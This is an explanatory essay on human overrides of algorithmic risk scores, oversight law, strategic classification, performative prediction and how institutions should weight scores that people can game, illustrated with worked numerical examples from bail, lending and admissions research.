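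Some staff override models well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a model when the score on the screen was wrong, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. But Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring a model were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In *Man and Machine*, a 2026 review of risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence on when overrides improve decisions is still limited.

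### Why a recommendation changes decisions

To turn a prediction of what will happen into a recommendation about what to do, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. The same prediction can therefore support many different recommendations. Institutions usually introduce predictions and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one changes people's behaviour.

Kentucky gave judges risk scores before it gave them recommendations based on those scores. The scores estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or get arrested again, and in June 2011 a new policy recommended that judges not set money bail when the risk was low or moderate. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* reproduces the scoring system, in which 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The lenient recommendation therefore applied only to defendants with 13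 points or fewer. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how bail decisions changed on either side of that cutoff.

After the policy began, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of this increase may have come from the prediction, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored before. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she attributes a 30% to 40% rise in lenient decisions near the line to the recommendation alone. The paper's latest abstract gives this range, replacing the 50% in her March 2024 draft. These are relative increases, so if judges had spared 40 out of every 100 such defendants from money bail, they would now spare 52 to 56.

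She also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from these people's scores, yet lenient bail for them rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges, because the people who designed it share the blame if a judge follows it and releases someone who then commits a crime.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, work out what such incentives do to decisions. Suppose that jailing a defendant who would have behaved costs c<sub>I</sub> and releasing one who then commits misconduct costs c<sub>II</sub>. A judge who cares only about these costs releases anyone whose chance of misconduct is at most

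$$p^* = \frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}}$$

With costs of 1 and 4 (invented figures), she releases people up to a risk of 20%. Now suppose that she also suffers personally if she goes against the model and turns out to be wrong. Her limits become

$$p_{\text{detain}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_{II}} \qquad p_{\text{release}} = \frac{c_I+\Delta_I}{c_I+c_{II}+\Delta_I}$$

where Δ<sub>II</sub> is the extra cost to her of a bad release that the model advised against, and Δ<sub>I</sub> the extra cost of a needless detention that it advised against. If Δ<sub>II</sub> is 5 and Δ<sub>I</sub> is 1, her limit falls to 10% when the model recommends detention and rises to 33% when it recommends release.

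The judge's risk estimate already includes whatever she has learned from the recommendation. If the model recommends detention, she jails a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%, even though she thinks releasing him would be better. For anyone between 10% and 33%, she follows the recommendation, and her own knowledge of the case goes unused. As the extra costs grow, this range widens until it covers every defendant, and the court then relies fully on the model even though the judge is free to override it.

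McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the model should less often give the recommendation that is risky to defy, or should answer "don't know" in uncertain cases. A judge who sees a neutral answer learns that the case is close and has no advice to defy. Withholding a risk score can help if people would read it as a recommendation, because the independence they gain may matter more than the information they lose. A court could also reduce the penalty for defying the model by making sure that nobody reviews an error more harshly because it was an override.

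Judges seem to follow recommendations more closely when mistakes could do them more harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of competitive judicial elections, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did little for public safety.

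### When reviewers ignore the score

Other studies have found that courts' models have little effect. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found little or no change in incarceration despite recommendations for leniency, and judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, since she counted bail decisions, and some of the people whom judges spared from money bail could have paid it and gone home anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

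Lee and colleagues ran a more direct test at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models in the same way on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart.

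Several differences from Kentucky could explain this. The university showed its officers a score from 1 to 10 without recommending a decision. The officers also had essays and reference letters, and they wanted to admit a varied class, a goal that no single prediction captures. Newspapers seldom report that a university rejected a promising applicant, so officers have little need of the protection that a recommendation gives a judge.

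Lee and colleagues take the result to mean that officers treated the score as one consideration among many, but it is equally consistent with officers ignoring the score. Every application carried a score, so the experiment can't show whether having one changed anything, and admissions have no agreed right answer to judge the officers against. If they did ignore the score, the university was relying almost entirely on its officers' judgement, even though it had a model.

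### Discretion on paper

An institution's formal rules are a poor guide to how much it relies on a model, yet many laws depend on those rules. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for a person to oversee a government model. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review" of important decisions.

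Green objects that, according to most research, people can't provide the oversight these policies require of them. He adds that the policies can then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty model by pointing to the person overseeing it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. The bail study supports the first objection for most judges, but the exceptions there and at the child welfare hotline show that it doesn't hold for everyone. Before an agency uses a model, Green would require it to justify the model in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval. For a bail court, that evidence would have to show that judges' overrides reduce misconduct, but they did not in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied.

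The EU's Court of Justice addressed discretion that exists only in name in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores produced by the agency SCHUFA. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have left a gap, because the agency could deny having made the decision and the lender could not explain the score. Such a score is lawful only under an exception, for instance where a national law authorises it and protects the people concerned.

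The Court relied on how often low scores led to refusal, but that rate can't show how many decisions the scores changed. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, an override rate of 5%. If its officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed about 5 decisions; if they would have refused only 40, the scores changed about 55. Telling these cases apart requires varying what the officers see, as Lee and colleagues did, and counting how many decisions change.

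The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on them, and disregard or reverse their output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Act gives staff the power to override, which the bail judges already had, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overrides improve decisions.

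### Overrides when people game the inputs

None of these studies tested overrides when people were manipulating the model's inputs. Bail is an especially poor guide because the model uses facts such as age, past arrests and pending charges, which a defendant can do little to change after arrest. The child welfare study comes closest, since the workers resisted wrong scores, but a technical fault had caused those errors. A family trying to lower its score would also have had a reason to hide the signs that made the workers suspicious.

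In the bail data, the average judge did 2.4 percentage points worse than the model. Gaming would therefore erase the model's advantage if it raised the model's misconduct rate by that much and left the judges' decisions unchanged. But the judges' decisions would get worse too, because judges use the same inputs and give them similar weight. A judge would narrow the gap only by having other information that defendants could not manipulate. Low-skill judges, for example, were harsher when a defendant's telephone number was missing, which is easier to fix than an arrest record.

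The hiring result is less secure than the bail result in this respect. Applicants can learn which answers a test rewards, and a manager who meets them may notice that someone who scored high for patience keeps interrupting. When few applicants have prepared, the manager's overrides may make hiring worse overall. After several years of coaching, they might improve it, so a firm that had banned overrides because of the early results would need to test the ban again.

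## How do people respond to a predictive rule, and does retraining help?

An institution that knows how much effort or money it takes people to change a model's inputs can allow for gaming when it sets its decision rule. Most institutions don't know this, so they wait until the model's accuracy drops and then retrain it on newer data. Since the new data show how people responded to the old rule, retraining can settle on a rule that makes avoidable mistakes.

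### The strategic classification model

Hardt and colleagues put the usual order of moves into symbols. The institution's published rule, *f*, accepts or rejects every possible set of inputs. An agent whose honest inputs are *x* responds with the inputs *y* that maximise

$$f(y) - c(x,y)$$

where *f*(*y*) is what the decision is worth to her and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Her choice, called her best response and written Δ(*x*), is the cheapest set of inputs that gets her accepted, or her honest inputs if that would cost too much. The institution anticipates this and chooses *f* to maximise

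$$\Pr[\,h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\,]$$

where *h*(*x*) is the correct decision given her honest inputs. Its aim is to accept the right people, whether or not the inputs it sees are honest, so a rule can be perfectly accurate even though many people game it.

Suppose that a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100 and that those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified. Ten people apply at each whole score, 1,010 in all. Acceptance is worth 1 to each of them and every added point costs 0.05, so nobody will add more than 20 points. (An applicant who would exactly break even makes the change.) Adding points doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Three possible cut-offs give these results:

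| Cut-off | Lowest true score accepted | Unqualified applicants accepted | Total cost to qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 200 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 100 | 27.5 |
| 80 | 60 | 0 | 105 |

The obvious cut-off, 60, admits everyone with a true score of 40 or more. A cut-off of 80 admits exactly the qualified applicants, but those with true scores below 80 now have to pay to reach it. Someone at 70 pays 0.50, and someone at 60 pays 1.00, which leaves no net gain from the loan. This cost to qualified applicants is the social burden of the rule.

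The lender could find the cut-off of 80 by taking past cases with honest scores, assuming that everyone adds 20 points whenever it helps, and counting the mistakes at each cut-off. Hardt and colleagues prove that a method of this kind comes close to the best possible accuracy when costs are separable. Roughly, this means that each set of inputs has its own cost, and moving from one set to another costs the difference. For example, a family with 50 books that wants to look like a family with 100 must buy 50 more. The institution can then rank all possible inputs by cost and set a single cut-off without losing accuracy. With unrestricted costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

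To use the method, the institution has to estimate a cost function. When Hardt and colleagues tried the method on review spam, it outperformed a standard classifier even with little gaming and substantial errors in the assumed costs.

When some applicants can game their scores more than others, the lender can't avoid mistakes with a single cut-off, as it could if everyone gamed equally well. Suppose two of the ten applicants at each score pay only 0.025 per point and can therefore add 40 points. At a cut-off of 80, the lender now accepts 40 unqualified people from this group, with true scores from 40 to 59. Raising the cut-off to 100 would exclude them, but it would also exclude 160 qualified applicants who pay the full price. No other cut-off sorts everyone correctly, because the right one is 80 for applicants who pay the full price and 100 for the rest.

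### Retraining as a loop

Suppose everyone pays 0.05 per point again, but the lender doesn't know this. It starts with a cut-off of 60 and retrains by choosing whichever cut-off would have made the fewest mistakes on the latest scores. To make its task easier, suppose it eventually learns whether each applicant was qualified, even those it rejected.

When the cut-off is 60, the applicants who report a score of exactly 60 include 200 who are unqualified and 10 who are qualified. Everyone who reports 61 or more is qualified. The lender therefore retrains and raises the cut-off to 61, and the applicants who can reach 61 now do so. The next retraining raises it to 62, and this continues until the cut-off reaches 70. At that point, 110 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants report exactly 70. Rejecting them all would cause more mistakes than accepting them all, so the lender keeps the cut-off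 at 70, and further retraining changes nothing.

The lender has reached a fixed point, meaning that its decision rule is the best one for the data produced under that rule. This rule still accepts 100 unqualified people, while a cut-off of 80 would accept none. The lender can't see this in its data, where a cut-off of 80 appears to wrongly reject the 200 qualified applicants who report scores between 70 and 79. That cut-off would in fact make no mistakes, because those applicants would raise their scores to 80 and the unqualified ones couldn't.

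Even a lender that starts with a cut-off of 80 may not keep it. Applicants with true scores from 60 to 79 all report 80, so nobody reports a score in that range, and every cut-off from 60 to 80 fits the data perfectly. If the lender's software happens to pick the lowest, the cut-off returns to 60 and unqualified applicants start gaming again.

### When retraining settles down

The idea of a rule that remains correct after people respond to it is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with it. Suppose a newspaper's forecast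 of a candidate's vote share affects how people vote. If a forecast of 0% leads to a result above 0%, and a forecast of 100% leads to a result below 100%, some forecast in between must match the result it causes.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to models that make a separate prediction about each case. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that judges a borrower risky may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Their framework also covers gaming, in which people change the inputs without changing the outcome. Podimata points out that the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, whereas strategic classification starts from what agents want.

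Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its settings, θ, and write *D*(θ) for the data that appear once the institution uses it. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a case *Z*. Retraining picks the settings that would have had the lowest average loss on the latest data:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same settings, so a performatively stable model is a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

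$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. The curvature γ describes how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values, and β limits how much a shift in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges when this ratio is below one, which happens when people respond mildly enough and the data favour one model clearly enough. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

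When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event happens if the model predicts a probability below one half and doesn't happen otherwise. If the model predicts 1, the event doesn't happen, so retraining changes the prediction to 0. The event then happens, so retraining changes the prediction back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. A traffic forecast could behave like this if drivers crowded onto every road predicted to be clear and avoided every road predicted to be busy.

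The theorem doesn't cover the lender's cut-off, because the lender's loss is a count of mistakes, which changes in jumps. The cut-off settled at 70 anyway, so retraining can converge without the theorem's guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. If a college later went back to its old rule, applicants would therefore face different costs of gaming it, and the college would probably receive different applications.

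### Why a stable rule need not be a good one

Stability means only that no other model would do better on the data produced under the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data an institution collects never give it reason to change its model. To find out whether another model would do better once in use, the institution has to try that model or know how people would respond to it.

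Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces itself performatively optimal:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Unlike retraining, this choice of model accounts for how the data will change, because θ now appears in both the loss and the data distribution. In strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues' institution looks for this rule. The optimal and stable models are close when people respond weakly, since the distance between them is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* limits how much the loss can change when the data shift by one unit.

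However, a stable model can be worse than the optimal one even when its predictions are exactly right. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with figures added here, shows how. Suppose an event happens in 70% of cases of a certain type, and each percentage point above 50% in the prediction raises this rate by 0.2 points. If the model predicts 70%, the event happens 74% of the time. If the institution retrains the model to predict 74%, the rate rises to 74.8%. Repeated retraining converges on a prediction of 75%, which matches the actual rate.

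But the model with the lowest expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) predicts 83.3%, although the event then happens only 76.7% of the time. Its error is lower because the higher prediction makes the event more common and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank that judged its model only by squared error might prefer one that overstated the risk of weak borrowers and so caused more of them to default. An institution that moves from stable to optimal models should check whether the lower error comes from sorting people better or from changing what happens to them.

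### Faster retraining can make gaming more common

Even in Perdomo and colleagues' framework, retraining more often isn't always the best way to deal with people who keep adapting. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, releasing every small update works well when people respond weakly to the model. When they respond strongly, the model converges faster if the institution collects more data between releases.

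Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, studied what happens when many lenders and many applicants adapt to one another. Lenders are either moderate or strict. Qualified applicants can leave their applications alone or pay to strengthen them, and unqualified applicants can fake their information or pay more to improve. In the basic version, lenders make these decisions:

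| Lender | Qualified, no change | Qualified, strengthens application | Unqualified, fakes | Unqualified, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Strict | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Unqualified applicants end up faking, because faking is easier than improving and gets the same decision from either type of lender. Couto and colleagues assume that a choice spreads within a group when it has a better outcome than the group's average, as it would if people and lenders copied whoever was doing well.

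The population can settle into two states. In one, all lenders are strict, qualified applicants pay to strengthen their applications, and fakers get no loans. In the other, all lenders are moderate, qualified applicants pay nothing, and fakers get loans. The second state is stable only if the share of qualified applicants exceeds λ/(λ + ρ), where ρ is the gain from a good loan and λ is the loss from a bad one. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 50, the share must exceed about 71%.

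Couto and colleagues set the share at 85% and tried thousands of starting mixtures. When lenders and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of the mixtures ended with moderate lenders and successful fakers. When lenders adapted five times as fast, 52% did. Faster adaptation by lenders didn't change the two stable states, but it made the population more likely to reach the one that is worse for lenders. In that state, a lender earns an average of 9.5 per applicant on these figures, compared with 17 when all lenders are strict.

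The payoffs suggest why. Once all the unqualified applicants are faking, a moderate lender does better than a strict one as long as fewer than about 56% of qualified applicants have strengthened their applications, because the strict lender turns away too many of those who haven't. Lenders who adapt quickly therefore become moderate before the qualified applicants have responded to strictness, and those applicants then have no reason to respond. Lenders who adapt slowly stay strict long enough for the qualified applicants to strengthen their applications first.

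This is limited evidence against frequent retraining, because the lenders choose between two levels of strictness by comparing profits and never fit a model to data. The percentages also treat every starting mixture as equally likely, but in real markets some may be more likely than others. Couto and colleagues note that Zrnic and others (2021) found lower risk for both sides when a single institution updated faster, and suggest that competition among lenders may explain the difference. Couto and colleagues' result doesn't show that lenders should retrain less often, only that retraining faster may not protect them.

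In another version of the model, moderate lenders could detect every fake, and 96% of starting mixtures ended with lenders being moderate, unqualified applicants improving honestly and qualified applicants facing no extra burden. In a different version, strict lenders told rejected applicants how to improve and accepted those who did, and some starting mixtures never settled. Faking spread while most lenders were moderate, so lenders became stricter and more applicants improved. Lenders then relaxed again to avoid losing qualified customers, and faking returned. A lender in such a cycle might take each fall in faking as proof that its latest change had worked.

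In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), Couto and colleagues modeled 300 players instead of unlimited populations, so that chance could affect the outcome. With 100 lenders who could detect every fake, the good outcome prevailed almost all the time. With only 10, the population spent about 14% of its time in the state where lenders are strict and qualified applicants pay, because a few lenders can all turn strict by chance, and applicants then adjust to them. But having fewer lenders didn't always make things worse. When lenders couldn't detect fakes, this state was most common with around 30 lenders.

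### Do people know the rule and respond to it well?

Hardt and colleagues assume that agents know the rule and find the easiest way to satisfy it. But institutions often keep their rules secret, and even people who can see a rule might respond to it badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested how 100 people recruited online respond to a visible rule. Each participant advised a family member on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. A bar chart showed exactly how much weight the system gave to each part of the application.

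Participants saw either two parts (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added), and the weights were either similar or unequal. Every part had a starting score out of 100. The first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. Participants therefore had to weigh the importance of each part against these diminishing returns, and most managed it only when the weights were similar:

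| What participants saw | Best possible answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 11 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 19 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 23 |

When the weights were unequal, participants typically spread their effort too evenly. With four parts, the best plan gave 8 hours to the interview and none to the LinkedIn profile. On average, participants spent about 4 hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on the profile. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of this to people underestimating large weights and overestimating small ones. A few participants instead put all 10 hours into the most important part.

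Each group had only 24 to 27 people, and the application was imaginary. Real applicants have more at stake and may pay coaches who know the system, so they might do better. But they would rarely see the weights, which should make the best response harder to find. The study is good evidence that publishing a rule doesn't ensure that people can respond to it efficiently, but weaker evidence of how far real applicants fall short of the best response.

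Ebrahimi and colleagues show that clumsy gaming can help or hurt the institution, depending on whether the people who fall short are mostly unqualified or mostly qualified. Their model also includes people who overshoot and people who never try because they think the cut-off is out of reach.

Which cut-off is better for the lender depends on how well applicants can game it. Suppose half of the applicants who need to raise their scores misjudge how to do it and fall short. With a cut-off of 60, everyone who needs to raise their score is unqualified, so the lender's mistakes fall from 200 to 100. With a cut-off of 80, everyone who needs to raise their score and has the means to is qualified, so its mistakes rise from none to 100. The two cut-offs are then equally accurate. If more than half fall short, 60 is better, because the cut-off of 80 relies on qualified applicants raising their scores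 successfully.

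## How much should an institution rely on a score that people can game?

A score that people can game usually still contains some information, so an institution shouldn't ignore it. But it should normally give the score less weight than its latest data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove this for an institution that sees a single score and makes decisions of varying size, such as credit limits. Such an institution does better if it commits to a weight below the fixed point, where retraining settles.

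### How the weight changes the score

Suppose that a bank sets each customer's credit limit from a score. Frankel and Kartik write the score as

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where η is the customer's true quality, the score she would have if she changed nothing. Her gaming ability is γ, and *m* describes how easy the score is for everyone to manipulate. The weight β is how much the credit limit rises when the score rises by one point. The limit itself is βx plus a constant.

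The formula follows from assuming that a customer wants a higher limit, but that raising her score by *b* points costs her b²/(2mγ), so each point costs more than the one before. One more point raises her limit by β and costs her b/(mγ). She stops when the two are equal, at b = mβγ. If the bank doubles the weight β, every customer therefore games twice as much. If the weight is zero, nobody games the score, but the bank isn't using it.

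Gaming does harm in this model only because customers differ in how well they do it. If they all had the same ability, every score would rise by the same amount and the bank could subtract it. Because their abilities differ, the bank can subtract only the average increase. Suppose *m* and the weight are both 1. A customer whose quality is one point above average then gets the same score as one of average quality whose gaming ability is one point above average. With a weight of 0.5, the first customer's score is still one point above average, but the second's is only half a point above. The bank can then tell them apart, although it also responds less to real differences in quality.

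### Two kinds of loss

The bank wants each limit to match the customer's quality, and its loss is the average squared gap between them. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality and the bank chooses the best constant, the loss is

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2\sigma_\eta^2 + m^2\beta^4\sigma_\gamma^2$$

where σ<sub>η</sub><sup>2</sup> and σ<sub>γ</sub><sup>2</sup> are the variances of quality and gaming ability. The first term is the cost of responding too little to quality. The second is the cost of rewarding gaming ability, and it grows with the fourth power of β because a higher weight both encourages gaming and increases its effect on the limit.

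In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, *m* and both variances are 1, so the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. A bank that ignored the score and gave every customer the same limit would have a loss of 1. A naive bank that learned from scores nobody had gamed would set β to 1, relying on the score fully, and would also have a loss of 1.

Retraining reduces the bank's loss a good deal. When the bank uses a weight of β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²). A bank that starts at 1 therefore moves to 0.5, then to 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at the fixed point of about 0.68, where its loss is about 0.318. The weight that minimizes the loss is lower, at about 0.59, and gives a loss of about 0.289.

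To explain the difference, Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the bank read the scores as well as possible. Misallocation is the extra error from reading them in some other way. In the example they are

$$L(\beta)=\underbrace{\frac{\beta^2}{1+\beta^2}}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{\left(\beta-\frac{1}{1+\beta^2}\right)^2(1+\beta^2)}_{\text{misallocation}}$$

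| Weight on the score | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best weight) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive full reliance) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the fixed point, misallocation is zero, its lowest possible value, so a small change in the weight barely raises it. Lost information is not at its minimum, and it falls roughly in proportion to any cut in the weight. If the bank cuts the weight by 0.01, lost information falls by 0.0064 and misallocation rises by only 0.0004. If it cuts the weight by 0.02, lost information falls twice as much, by 0.0128, but misallocation rises roughly four times as much, by 0.0015. Economists call the fall in lost information a first-order effect and the rise in misallocation a second-order effect. Each further cut helps less, and once the weight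 reaches 0.59, cutting it more no longer helps the bank.

This argument shows only that lowering the weight slightly from the fixed point helps. Frankel and Kartik also prove that the best weight overall is lower than every positive fixed point, whether or not quality and gaming ability are correlated.

### How far to cut the weight

The best weight depends on how much gaming ability varies compared with quality. Frankel and Kartik summarise this in one number, k = mσ<sub>γ</sub>/σ<sub>η</sub>, which is 1 in the example. When gaming ability is unrelated to quality, their formulas give the following results, with losses as fractions of the loss from ignoring the score.

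| *k* | Loss from naive full reliance | Fixed point | Loss at fixed point | Best weight | Loss at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.152 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |

When *k* is 2, taking the score at face value causes four times the loss of ignoring it. Moving from face value to the fixed point removes most of that loss, and moving to the best weight removes another 8% or so. Institutions that set their weights on honest data and never checked them again therefore have the most to gain, while those that already retrain regularly would see only a modest improvement.

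A bank also doesn't need to know *k* precisely. Frankel and Kartik show that when gaming ability and quality are unrelated, the best weight is always at least 79% of the fixed point. In all three rows of the table, cutting the retrained weight by a tenth would capture at least 85% of the possible gain.

### Adding judgement that people cannot move

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the institution knows only the score. The effect of adding the institution's own judgement can be calculated from the model, but that calculation extends their results.

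Suppose that a loan officer estimates each customer's quality from evidence the customer can't influence. The officer's errors have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to quality or gaming ability. The bank puts a weight of β on the score and α on the officer's estimate. Customers respond only to β, so with *m* and the other variances still equal to 1, the loss is

$$L(\beta,\alpha) = (1-\beta-\alpha)^2+\beta^4+\alpha^2$$

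Setting the derivatives with respect to α and β to zero gives two conditions:

$$1-\beta-\alpha=\alpha \qquad\qquad 1-\beta-\alpha=2\beta^3$$

The first gives α = (1 − β)/2. Substituting this into the second gives 1 − β = 4β³, so β = 0.5. The best weights are 0.5 on the score and 0.25 on the bank's own judgement. The remaining 0.25 goes to the average for all customers, which is the bank's best guess before it knows anything about a particular customer.

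A bank that retrains treats the errors in the scores as given and ignores the extra gaming that a higher weight would cause, so its second condition has β³ in place of 2β³. It settles on weights of about 0.59 for the score and 0.205 for its own judgement.

| What the bank uses | Weight on the score | Weight on own judgement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, naive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Own judgement only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
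| Score only, fixed point | 0.68 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Score only, best weight | 0.59 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Both, fixed point | 0.59 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Both, best weights | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

If customers reported honestly, the score in this example would be perfect and the bank would not need the officer's estimate. Gaming alone raises the weight on her estimate from zero to half the weight on the score. The score still gets more weight because her estimate alone gives a loss of 0.5.

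Adding the officer's judgement also helps the bank more here than choosing the score's weight well. Starting from the fixed point with the score alone, the bank can reduce its loss from 0.318 to 0.289 by cutting the weight, or to 0.205 by adding the officer and continuing to retrain. Adding her remains the better choice until her error variance reaches about 5.9, at which point she judges quality far less accurately than the naive score does. The bank should still adjust the score's weight to her ability. The best weights on the score and her estimate are 0.56 and 0.09 if her error variance is 4, and 0.39 and 0.49 if it is 0.25.

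These figures assume that the bank combines the two estimates by formula. They don't apply if the officer can override the score whenever she likes, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions when they had that freedom. A bank could still use her information by asking her to record an estimate before she sees the score and then giving that estimate a fixed weight.

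Customers may be able to influence the officer too. Suppose they can move her estimate as easily as the score, and the same people are good at both. The best weights are then about 0.51 on the score and 0.19 on her estimate, and the loss rises from 0.1875 to 0.214. If the bank wrongly assumed that nobody could influence her and kept the weights at 0.5 and 0.25, its loss would be 0.223. If skill at influencing officers were unrelated to skill at raising scores, the loss would be only 0.191, because the two kinds of gaming would partly cancel out. But it seems more realistic that the same people are good at both, since a customer who pays for advice on raising a score can also pay for advice on the interview.

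### The temptation to use all the data

Using the best weight requires commitment, which means keeping to an announced rule even when another rule would fit the resulting data better. When the bank uses the score alone with a weight of 0.59, customers game less and the scores become more informative. An analyst studying the new data would correctly find that a weight of 0.74, higher than even the fixed point, fits them better.

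If the bank took the analyst's advice, its loss would at first fall from 0.289 to 0.258, since customers would still be responding to the old weight. Once they had adjusted, it would rise to 0.370. Further retraining would bring the weight back to 0.68 and the loss to 0.318, leaving the bank permanently worse off than before the change. This would be hard to recognise because the change would at first seem to have worked.

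Competition makes commitment harder. Suppose that 100 similar banks all use a weight of 0.59, and customers decide how much to game based on the market as a whole. If one bank raises its weight to 0.74, customers hardly change how much they game, and that bank makes better decisions than its rivals because their lower weight still limits gaming. Every bank has the same incentive, so they all end up at the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik treat the fixed point as a prediction for competitive markets. They suggest that college admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more, since no single college can discourage students from studying to the test.

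A firm such as Google is better placed, because websites try to raise their rankings on Google in particular and will respond if its rule changes. For competitive markets, Frankel and Kartik mention government intervention and collusion as ways to reach a lower weight. Customers would also gain on average. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the cost of gaming is proportional to β², so lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 would cut it by about 25%. But a rule limiting how banks may use a score would need good evidence that customers differ in gaming ability. If they don't, the rule would make lending less accurate.

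### Using a scoring agency as a commitment

A lender that can't commit to a decision rule may be able to rely on someone who can commit to a scoring formula. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an agency that combines several inputs, all of which applicants can distort, into one score. The agency commits to its formula and wants lenders to make accurate decisions. The lender sees only the score and may use it however it likes.

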